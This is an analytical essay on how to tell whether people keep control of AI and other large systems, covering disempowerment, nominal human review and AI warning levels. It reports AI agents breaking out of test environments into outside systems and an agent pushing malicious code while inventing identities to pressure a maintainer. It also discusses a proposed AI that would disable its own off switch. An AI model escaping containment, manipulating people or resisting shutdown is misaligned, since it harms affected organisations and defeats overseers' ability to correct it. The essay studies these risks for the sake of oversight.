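
People could keep all their skills and still lose influence over a system that no longer needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over whole economies, states and cultures in this way, without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
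2. People keep these systems on their side partly by steering them, for example by voting, boycotting and striking. The systems also depend on human work, taxes and consent, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably content.
3. As AI replaces human work and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
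5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it.
6. If all the systems drift away from people together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently. In the worst case they can't meet their basic needs.

The argument depends most on the claim that these systems serve people because the systems need people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century and household spending about 70%, so the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. They also cite states that rely on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

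Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and stayed one. Pensioners are another. They do little paid work, but many democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Deliberate steering, such as voting, can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while officials, judges and soldiers respect them, and that AI could replace these people too. We can't settle this with past data, because no society has ever been able to do without human labour.

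Part of what people would lose is luck in Brian Barry's sense, meaning that they get what they want without having to bring it about. A child is lucky in this sense if her government pays for her schooling because it wants skilled taxpayers. As AI takes over the work, she could lose that funding and a union could lose its power to stop the trains, but only the union would be losing control.

### What to count

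Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people have left, and suggest what to measure. These are some of their measures, with the main way each could mislead:

| Proposed measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | If AI does ten times as much work at a twentieth of the price, spending on it halves |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | It measures delegation, which people may be able to reverse |
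| AI spending that nobody supervises | A firm budget limit may keep it harmless |
| Share of popular content that people created | People may still choose and edit what AI produces |
| Complexity of legislation | Tax law baffled people long before AI, and AI can help to explain it |
| How far elections and other democratic mechanisms change outcomes | Policy may change after an election for other reasons |

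A high share of decisions made by AI doesn't show that humans have lost control, even though the share seems to measure control directly. The owner of a hotel chain who leaves 98% of decisions to an AI manager is still in control if an independent bookkeeper sends her the accounts every week, she can dismiss the AI in a day, and a human manager is ready to take over at slightly lower profits.

Five years later the AI still makes 98% of the decisions. She can still dismiss it, but rival chains have become so efficient that a human manager would bankrupt her within six months. She has lost control of how her hotels are run, yet an observer tracking only the AI's share of decisions would see no change. The observer would learn more by estimating each year what it would cost her to take the decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce human control in this way, since companies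 that insist on close human oversight will fall behind.

The effect of elections is probably the best measure on the list, because it shows whether people's choices still change anything. Researchers could look for policy shifts after a change of government, as Wood and Waterman did for US agencies. They would have to repeat this over decades, since elections are infrequent.

Kulveit and colleagues list as open research questions both how far any of these measures could move before people lost control and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Economic growth won't provide a warning, because in their milder scenario people grow richer while a shrinking part of the economy responds to what they want.

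### Rival definitions of losing control of AI

Companies and legislators usually mean something more sudden when they talk about losing control of AI, but their definitions differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, nobody controls the system and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote both in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. If a company spent a day unable to shut down a model and then succeeded, it would have lost control under the European definition but probably not under the report's.

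A bill before the US Senate goes further. Read literally, it covers any AI that behaves contrary to its instructions, which might include a chatbot that answers in English when someone has asked for French. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, worry that vague definitions could lead people to raise false alarms and to miss real ones. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for how many people an event harms and how badly, and one for how hard it is to stop. From these they derived three grades:

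- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The damage is too small to count as a national-level event in US risk assessments.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do it at a high cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

These grades could help a government decide how many emergency staff it needs, but they measure harm rather than control. They also leave out gradual disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain to grade.

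*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control by what people can still do. It studies AI developers that let AI agents change their own code and infrastructure. Such a developer has lost control when its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt these changes in time to prevent serious harm.

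Suppose AI agents have rewritten a company's payroll software so thoroughly that nobody can check or undo their work, but everyone still gets the right pay. This case would not yet register on Stix and colleagues' scales, but the company has already lost control under Carlucci and colleagues' definition if an error would do serious harm before anyone could correct it. That definition is more useful to someone who wants to act before the first payroll error.

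The time limit for reversing an agent's work matters a great deal. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes an hour and monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag a bad one. By then the agent has made about 100 more, some of which may build on the bad one. If engineers can check and undo 20 changes an hour, they need about five hours. They can halt the agent at once, but if the bad change would let in an intruder within two hours, they can't reverse its work in time.

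Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in AI developers' published safety frameworks and the applicable regulations, taken together. These documents assign nobody to four important tasks, including pausing or restricting the AI and reporting incidents. They give someone the power to expand a model's use without giving anyone the power to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these tasks privately, but outsiders then can't check whether anyone is able to do them.

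### Nominal control

People can lose control of an AI that does nothing to resist them if they stop exercising meaningful oversight. The International AI Safety Report calls this passive loss of control. People often keep the formal authority to overrule the AI, but they are then in control in name only.

Suppose an AI decides 4,000 benefit claims a day and ten officers must approve them all. With seven working hours each, they have about a minute per claim. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, they can check only 210 claims, or about 5%, although the office can truthfully report that a human approved every decision.

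Laws against fully automated decisions can encourage companies to have people approve decisions without reviewing them. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts with no human review from 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed the fine. If Uber had hired a clerk to approve every deactivation without reading it, the drivers would have been no better off.

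The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make human involvement meaningful. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the AI's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is the chief scientific adviser at a British ministry but was writing in a personal capacity.

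An observer can check for each of these conditions:

| What the reviewer needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer sees the AI's score but not the file |
| Time | The typical review is shorter than the time it takes to read a file |
| Independence | Reviewers judge the same file differently when someone changes the AI's recommendation |
| Power to act | Reviewers must justify every disagreement to a manager but never an approval |

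The committee also found that people are often unaware that AI affects them. Someone who doesn't know that software refused her loan is unlikely to complain, so an agency that relies on complaints to find mistakes will miss a mistake in her case. The committee called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The government made no commitments by its deadline for replying, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

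Under Colorado rules that apply from January 2027, if a recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate, the state will presume that the score influenced the hiring decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that an employer who disputes this will need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how long she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. Few employers have such records, so the rule may be most useful for getting them to keep some.

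### Tracking and tracing

Nobody can review every decision of a self-driving car, but people may still control how it drives. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, an idea they took from the debate over autonomous weapons. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition is that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and bears responsibility for what it does.

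Whether a system tracks human reasons depends on whose reasons are relevant. Robodebt responded well to ministers' wish for savings but not to Parliament's reason for assessing income fortnight by fortnight. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a scale that runs from the reasons of people close to the machine, such as a driver in a hurry, to those of society at large, such as the wish for safe streets. A car that speeds because its passenger is late tracks the passenger's reasons but not society's.

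Calvert and others developed a way to score tracing in automated driving. They list everyone who might influence the car and rate how far each can exert meaningful control. The score can show that no one is capable of meaningful control over the car, but not whether the car does what people want, because it leaves out tracking.

A government could test tracking by changing a reason the AI should act on and checking whether its decisions change to match. Suppose a minister orders that missing payslips must no longer count against applicants, which should alter the result in 200 of 500 test files. If the AI changes its decision in 190 of those 200 files and in none of the others, it tracks the order well. To test tracing, the government could ask the responsible official to predict the AI's decisions on files she hasn't seen. If she predicts no better than someone unfamiliar with the system,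 her responsibility for its decisions is only formal.

### Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received unaltered advice and scored 85% on average. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73%. Because the errors affected only three cases, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 23 points than 12.

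The same year, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, using reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They controlled whether the chatbot people could consult gave right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, people did 25 points better than those without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

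Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

None of these experiments reproduces a real office, where reviewers may have learned an AI's weaknesses by working with it for a year. But the experiments also included far more errors than a good AI would make, which probably made each error easier to catch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes as it improves, even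 if they lose none of their skill.

### Override rates and planted errors

Organisations often know how many of an AI's decisions their staff overrule. A low number can look like a sign that the staff have control in name only. The table shows three offices that each review 10,000 decisions.

| | AI's errors | Errors that reviewers catch | Correct decisions that they overturn | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
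|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 900 |
| Poor AI, reviewers who overrule at random | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1% | 1,080 |

The override rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether human review is a safeguard or a formality. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be correcting the AI's mistakes or replacing its good decisions with worse ones.

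A manager can estimate how often reviewers catch an AI's errors by planting some. She mixes recommendations she knows to be wrong into the normal flow, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before they affect anyone. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with an uncertainty range of about 69% to 80%. If they catch 15 of 20, the range is about 53% to 89%, which is too wide to be of much use.

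The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate how many real errors they miss. If they catch 75% of the planted errors and 300 real ones over the same period, the AI probably made about 400 errors, and 100 got through. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Managers can come close to meeting that assumption by planting mistakes the AI has made before, about as often as it makes them. They should also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

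A reviewer who notices a mistake may still be unable to correct it. To check for this, a manager could track some of the recommendations that reviewers rejected and see whether the applicants eventually got a different result from the one the AI recommended.

One could reasonably object that reviewers shouldn't overrule an AI that is better than they are. If the AI is right 98% of the time and reviewers are right 90% of the time, having them redo every case would add mistakes. The office could give up case-by-case review and still control the system as a whole. The officers who had a minute for each of 4,000 claims could fully examine 210 random ones instead. If they found that the error rate had risen, their managers could withdraw the AI, provided they had a replacement.

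### Empowerment

A more general measure comes from research on robots. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later surroundings:

empowerment = max I(action; later condition)

Here I is the number of bits that someone would learn about the action by seeing only the later condition. The maximum is over how often the agent takes each action. Suppose a person has four buttons:

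| Where the buttons lead | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| All four to the same outcome | 0 bits |
| Two to one outcome and two to another | 1 bit |
| Each to a different outcome | 2 bits |
| Each to any of four outcomes at random | 0 bits |

In the second row, someone who sees the outcome can tell which pair of buttons the person chose from, but not which of the two they pressed. The last row has as many outcomes as the third, but the person has no influence over which one occurs. Touchette and Lloyd's limit concerns the information a controller takes in, while empowerment measures how much information it can put out through its actions. A reviewer who reads every file but whose rejections the software always reverses takes in plenty of information but has no empowerment.

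Unreliable controls lower empowerment, just as an unreliable sensor supplies less information. Empowerment also depends on how far ahead we measure an action's effects. A minister's choice between two policies may have one bit of influence on what an agency does next month and none on what it does next year, if the agency has returned to its old habits by then.

The measure doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to people. An official who can choose among four colours of letterhead scores 2 bits, while one who can grant or refuse a pension scores only 1. An observer judging a claim about control should therefore count only differences in the outcome the claim is about.

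### An AI that tries to preserve human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should aim to increase human power, which they measure by the goals people could reach. The AI doesn't need to know which goals people actually have. Leaving out a discount for delay, and with the setting that Heitzig and Potham favour, a person's power in bits is

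power = log₂ (sum over possible goals of the squared chance of reaching each)

Four buttons that reliably lead to four different goals give 2 bits, as before. If each button works only 70% of the time and otherwise leads to one of the other three goals, the sum is 4 × 0.7² = 1.96, which gives 0.97 bits. Four such buttons give slightly less control than two that always work.

When the AI adds up power across people, it gives the most weight to those who have the least. Under one setting of the formula, if four people each had two options, the AI would never reduce one of them to a single option to give the other three more power, however much they gained.

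Heitzig and Potham worked out how such an AI would behave in simple models, and much of that behavior is attractive. It would offer people fewer options if they were likely to choose badly from a long list. If people gave mistaken orders 10% of the time, it would ask them once to confirm an important order.

The AI would also usually let people pause it but disable the button that destroys it, because its help increases their power and destroying it would permanently reduce that power. It would then be raising total measured human power by removing people's ability to get rid of it, which they would need most if its calculations were wrong. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when measured human power rises. But if a government's claim to be in control includes being able to replace the AI, it would have lost control, whatever the total.

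The AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and it might gain more power for itself than for them. Its calculations depend on a model of how people behave and what they could want. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in this model could lead to wishful thinking. They have not yet tested the approach on real people and leave methods for larger settings to a later paper.

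An office can already run a crude version of the test. It could send pairs of identical dummy claims through its system, have an officer approve one claim in each pair and reject the other, and check a month later whether the system has scheduled payments for only the approved claims.

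## Combining the signs into a judgement

An office that sends pairs of dummy claims through its system finds out whether its officers' decisions take effect. It doesn't find out whether the officers notice mistakes, or whether anyone could replace the software. To judge whether people control a large system, an observer has to test every part of steering and then combine the results:

1. Write down all six parts of the control claim.
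2. Name the strongest candidate controllers, starting with the one in charge and adding any coalition that could do more.
3. Test each part of steering for each candidate.
4. Grade each candidate's control.

This procedure is a synthesis of measures from engineering, economics and political science, and no institution has adopted it. It uses four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
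| Intact | The control claim is true, with some margin | An airliner with everything working |
| Impaired | The claim is still true, but a margin or backup has gone | An airliner that can still land after losing one of its two engines |
| Lost but recoverable | The claim is false, but a known step could make it true again within a time and cost fixed in advance | A stalled aircraft with enough height to recover |
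| Lost | The claim is false and nobody knows of such a step | The Ohio grid in 2003, once the cascade had begun |

Sometimes the right judgement is that the controller never had control, or that the evidence is too thin to tell. Control that goes unused still counts as control, provided the controller could use it in practice.

The tests in step 3 could look like this:

| Part of steering | Measurement | What counts as failure | Commonest false alarm |
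|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal | Time from a proposal to a decision, including decisions to drop a goal | No decision before the system leaves its safe set | The controller chose to keep the old goal |
| Seeing the system | Plant a harmless fault and time its discovery | Discovery takes longer than the time left for correction | A figure is wrong but has no bearing on the outcome |
| Having orders carried out | Follow a random sample of orders to the end | Staff carry out too few to keep the outcome in range | The order works slowly and the observer checks too early |
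| Moving the outcome | Change the instrument for a reason unrelated to the outcome and measure the response | The whole range of uncertainty falls short of the effect needed | Instrument and outcome look unrelated because the controller is steering well |
| Acting in time | Add up the delays in detection, decision, transmission and effect | The total exceeds the time left in the safe set | People decide slowly, but an automatic rule has already acted |
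| Overcoming the system's reactions | Watch the outcome while the instrument is at its limit | The outcome keeps moving away | The controller is holding back |
| Acting together | Find the smallest coalition that would be enough, and time its past agreements | Its members cannot make a binding deal in time | They could agree but prefer not to |
| Stopping or replacing the system | Halt it in a drill and measure how much a substitute can carry | The disruption exceeds the acceptable cost | An official calls it impossible without asking the staff who would do it |

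### Which failures are enough

Most of these parts are necessary for control, so if any one of those fails, the claim of control is false. A controller who can't see the system doesn't know which order to give, and a perfect order achieves nothing if staff ignore it or the instrument has stopped working. Chin and colleagues likewise require all four of their conditions for being in control. An observer who is 90% sure of each of seven necessary parts, with unrelated doubts about each, should be only 48% sure that all seven are in place.

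Within a link, one thing can often replace another. Chin and colleagues point out that a delivery company can replace a lost truck, but not if an earthquake has stopped most of its drivers. They also give the example of the Titanic, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Two alarm systems that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. FirstEnergy's backup alarm server failed within minutes of the main one.

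Strength can also partly make up for slowness. In the earlier example with 20% growth, a four-period delay shrank the safe set from 5 to 2.4. A controller with twice the strength and the same delay would have a safe set of 4.8, almost as large as the original. A controller who can no longer steer the system may still be able to fall back on stopping it, but only if people can bear the stoppage.

Suppose a minister says she can keep the share of disability claims decided within 30 days at 90% or more, and restore it within six months if applications rise by up to 30%. Applications rise by 30% and the share falls to 70%. The agency reports 92%, but an auditor's sample reveals the true figure, so she can still see the problem. Staff carry out 95% of her orders. Her strongest instrument is overtime pay, but in a trial in randomly chosen offices it raises the share by only 4 to 9 points, and she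 needs 20.

The minister has lost control, however well she does on the other tests. But the cabinet can lend her trained staff from another agency within two months, and has solved a problem of this size that way before. She can therefore regain control, and the cabinet still has it.

An average score would hide the minister's problem. If she scored 9 out of 10 on seven parts and 1 on the eighth, her average would be 8. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the eighth root, would still be 6.8. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), both methods let a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another, and analysts who don't want this need a different method. The lowest score is the best guide for links in a chain, but the highest is usually more accurate for substitutes within a link.

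The Democracy Matrix, an index of political systems, combines the two ideas. A country with strong opposition parties can count as democratic despite a weak civil society, but it must have at least some civil society.

### Why one sign is not enough

Although control ends when any one link breaks, a single sign is rarely enough to show that a link has broken. Suppose people have lost control of 2% of the systems an observer might examine, and a sign appears in 80% of those systems and 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 systems, 200 are out of control and 160 of them show the sign, but so do 980 of the other 9,800. A system that shows the sign therefore has about a 14% chance (160 in 1,140) of being out of control.

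| Signs observed | Chance that people have lost control |
|---|---|
| One | 14% |
| Two independent signs | 57% |
| Three independent signs | 91% |
| Three signs, when a shared cause makes all three appear in 2% of the other systems | 34% |
| Three signs that always occur together | 14% |

Signs are independent here if, once we know whether people have lost control, seeing one sign doesn't make the others more or less likely. A recession could make the signs dependent by delaying the statistics, overloading the staff and pushing the outcome out of range at the same time, even though the controller could still bring the outcome back into range.

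An observer can easily count one sign twice. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather, at a time when NASA was under pressure to fly 24 missions a year. Chin and colleagues note that we can see this as a part that couldn't cope with the cold, or as a goal of launching quickly that conflicted with launching safely. An observer who entered the accident under both "moving the outcome" and "setting a goal" would be recording the same piece of evidence twice.

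Two signs can be correlated without duplicating each other. In the OECD's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, yet they may measure different things. Good signs of lost control ought to be correlated, because a real loss produces all of them. To judge whether they are duplicates, the observer needs to know how often they appear together when control is intact.

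The 80% and 10% in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for AI. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, list 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, such as unexpected connections to outside computers. They drew on 14 expert interviews to rank each trace by how easily people could observe it and how much it would reveal. For example, they rate activity at an inhuman pace as a poor sign because it is easy to mimic. But they couldn't check the rankings against real cases, because nobody had confirmed one as of June 2026.

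### Showing that nobody can steer

One success is enough to refute the claim that no one can steer a system. Experience can support the claim only through failed attempts, which never prove it because the next controller might succeed. Failures by the best-placed controllers count most. If a town council fails to lower national inflation, we learn nothing about whether the central bank could.

A failure is the strongest evidence of lost control when the controller used its best instrument at full strength and gave it time to work, which Britain didn't do with interest rates in 1992. Repeated failures strengthen the evidence if they are independent, because a controller that normally succeeds half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. But if all five attempts relied on the same faulty forecast, their failures are little more evidence than a single failure.

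Successes need checking too, because the outcome might have recovered anyway, or the success might not support the claim being made. A regulator that calms a run on one small bank has shown that somebody can influence depositors, but not that anybody could handle simultaneous runs on ten large banks. The Federal Reserve's success under Volcker was much more informative, because it came after more than a decade of rising inflation.

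A physical limit can support the negative without any attempt, as when a grid failure spreads faster than any existing switch can act.

The claim that somebody is in control is similarly hard to prove. It covers every disturbance on its list, so a single failure can refute it, while even ten quiet years leave it unproven. The observer therefore has to decide who should produce the evidence. Controllers usually have the best access to the system and can arrange tests, so it is reasonable to ask them to demonstrate their control and to treat any untested ability as unknown.

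### When a test would be too dangerous

Nobody will start a nationwide bank run to find out whether regulators could stop it. Aviation researchers face a similar difficulty, because tests can't fully reproduce the combinations of hazards that cause pilots to lose control. Belcastro, Newman and colleagues therefore collected 278 accidents and incidents from 1996 to 2010, in which 7,254 people on board died, for *Aircraft Loss of Control*. They are working out the order of the hazards in each to build realistic test scenarios for simulators.

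Eight of these events involved blockages in the tubes or ports that feed the airspeed and altitude instruments. Five of them killed a total of 567 people, and nobody died in the other three. The circumstances differed, so the events aren't directly comparable, but they show that such a fault need not be fatal. Belcastro and colleagues stress that loss of control can be recoverable at first and become unrecoverable if nobody deals with it.

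In a market or a bureaucracy, a small trial can substitute for a dangerous experiment. US regulators often close a failed bank on a Friday and reopen it under a new owner on Monday. This is good evidence that the procedure works for one bank, but regulators might run out of buyers if a hundred banks failed in the same week.

In a natural experiment, a change occurs that no observer would dare to make deliberately. A labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, and people kept trading by accepting one another's cheques. Shopkeepers and publicans knew which customers would be able to pay. The same method might fail in a large city where shops don't know most of their customers.

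Simulations can include any disaster, but mistakes in their models carry over into their results. A simulation deserves more trust if it has correctly predicted the result of a real drill.

Drills test how real people would handle an emergency. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe two tabletop exercises that their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, ran on an imagined AI emergency. The exercises revealed a gap in people's knowledge of what losing control of AI could lead to. The leading AI companies are reportedly running their own scenarios, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware). Talking through an emergency can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't show whether the off switch works.

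### Setting the thresholds

The control claim determines when a link has failed. The minister's overtime pay failed because she needed 20 points and could get at most 9. How sure an observer should be before anyone acts depends on the costs of being wrong. If acting would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when

chance of loss > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of missed loss)

Suppose regulators suspect that they have lost control of a payment network. Closing it needlessly would cost 5 billion, and missing a real loss of control would cost 20 billion. Closing the network is therefore justified if the chance that they have lost control is above 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. In the earlier example, the chance is 14% after one sign, which is too low, but rises to 57% after two independent signs, which is high enough. An inspection costing 10 million would probably be worth ordering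 after the first sign.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make losing control of AI a security priority. In this formula, a 5% threshold implies that a missed loss of control is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to accept if the missed loss is a catastrophe and the false alarm means some extra monitoring, but harder to accept if a false alarm means turning off software that hospitals depend on.

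If an alarm goes off falsely several times a day, as one based on the branching ratio might, people will soon stop taking it seriously.

Weighing these harms is a value judgement, as the OECD says of the weights in any index. The people who would be harmed should have a say, perhaps through a legislature, and the controller should not decide alone. Somebody also has to set the thresholds before the readings arrive, or officials can move them to get the result they want. In November 2026 California and Congress put forward proposals for emergency AI shutdowns without defining the triggers, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

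A threshold set in advance can still be wrong, so it has to be tested on new cases, as does the three-envelope rule for aircraft. Staff may also work to meet a published threshold rather than to keep control of the system (Goodhart's law), so they shouldn't know when a test is coming or what it will contain.

### What officials have to gain

Officials have reasons to claim control they lack. A minister who admits she has lost control may lose her job, and a bank regulator who does so may start a run. Officials also have reasons to plead helplessness when they do have control, because nobody can blame them for failing to do the impossible and because it can help them get more money or new powers. Companies can plead helplessness too, when they would rather not pay for a change.

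An official's statement carries little information if she would have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a regulator says it is in control in 95% of the cases where it is and in 90% of those where it isn't. If the chance that it had lost control was 2% beforehand, the statement lowers it only to 1.9%.

An official's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the official's own interest, such as when an agency that wants a larger budget says its present powers are enough. Better still, the observer can ask a regulator to predict publicly how an outcome will change after its next action, and by when, so that others can check the prediction. If the regulator is right many times about things that were hard to guess, its motives matter much less.

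Outside observers have interests too. An auditor may want the agency's next contract, and a campaign group may find it easier to raise money in an emergency. Publishing the test files and the method lets people who distrust the observers repeat the work.

### The 2026 warning levels for AI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have proposed a graded scheme for AI, based on the methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It looks for seven kinds of behaviour in AI models: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, and drifting away from safe behaviour over time. These are the levels in shortened form:

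| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Nobody has observed any of these behaviours |
| 1, low | They appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more behaviours in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
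| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is widespread |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. This distinction, the most useful feature of the scheme, is close to the one between "lost but recoverable" and "lost".

The institute applied the levels in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which covers three sets of incidents from that summer. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project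 and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised the attempt and refused the code.

The Institute for Security and Technology rated all of this Level 2, although it counted three of the seven behaviours in the open-source case, and three in one case is among the conditions for Level 4. The scheme doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires all its conditions or only one. If it requires all of them, the case doesn't qualify, because the British testers found no evidence of harm. If one is enough, it does. The conditions for Level 3 are joined by "and/or", so two behaviours in one system seem to be enough for that level, and it is hard to see why this case was rated lower.

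A more basic problem is that the scheme mostly grades what AI does, not whether people can steer it. In the open-source case the agent's behaviour was alarming, but a person stopped it. Anthropic's case was worse in one respect, because the company didn't identify the earliest incident, from April, until late July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. A control claim that required Anthropic to notice such a breach within a day would have been false for those months. The warning levels don't account for this delay.

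The scheme can also miss a loss of control. If an AI behaves perfectly while the staff who should check its work approve all of it without reading it, none of the seven behaviours appears and the level is 0. Bollinger and colleagues found that as an agent proves useful, people review its work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. They recommend monitoring how people respond to AI as well as what the AI does.

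The levels apply only to general-purpose AI and do not specify a controller, outcome or deadline. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be widely used and people may have too little time to contain it. The institute could make the scheme more useful by recording, for every incident, who noticed it, how long that took and whether that person could stop it.
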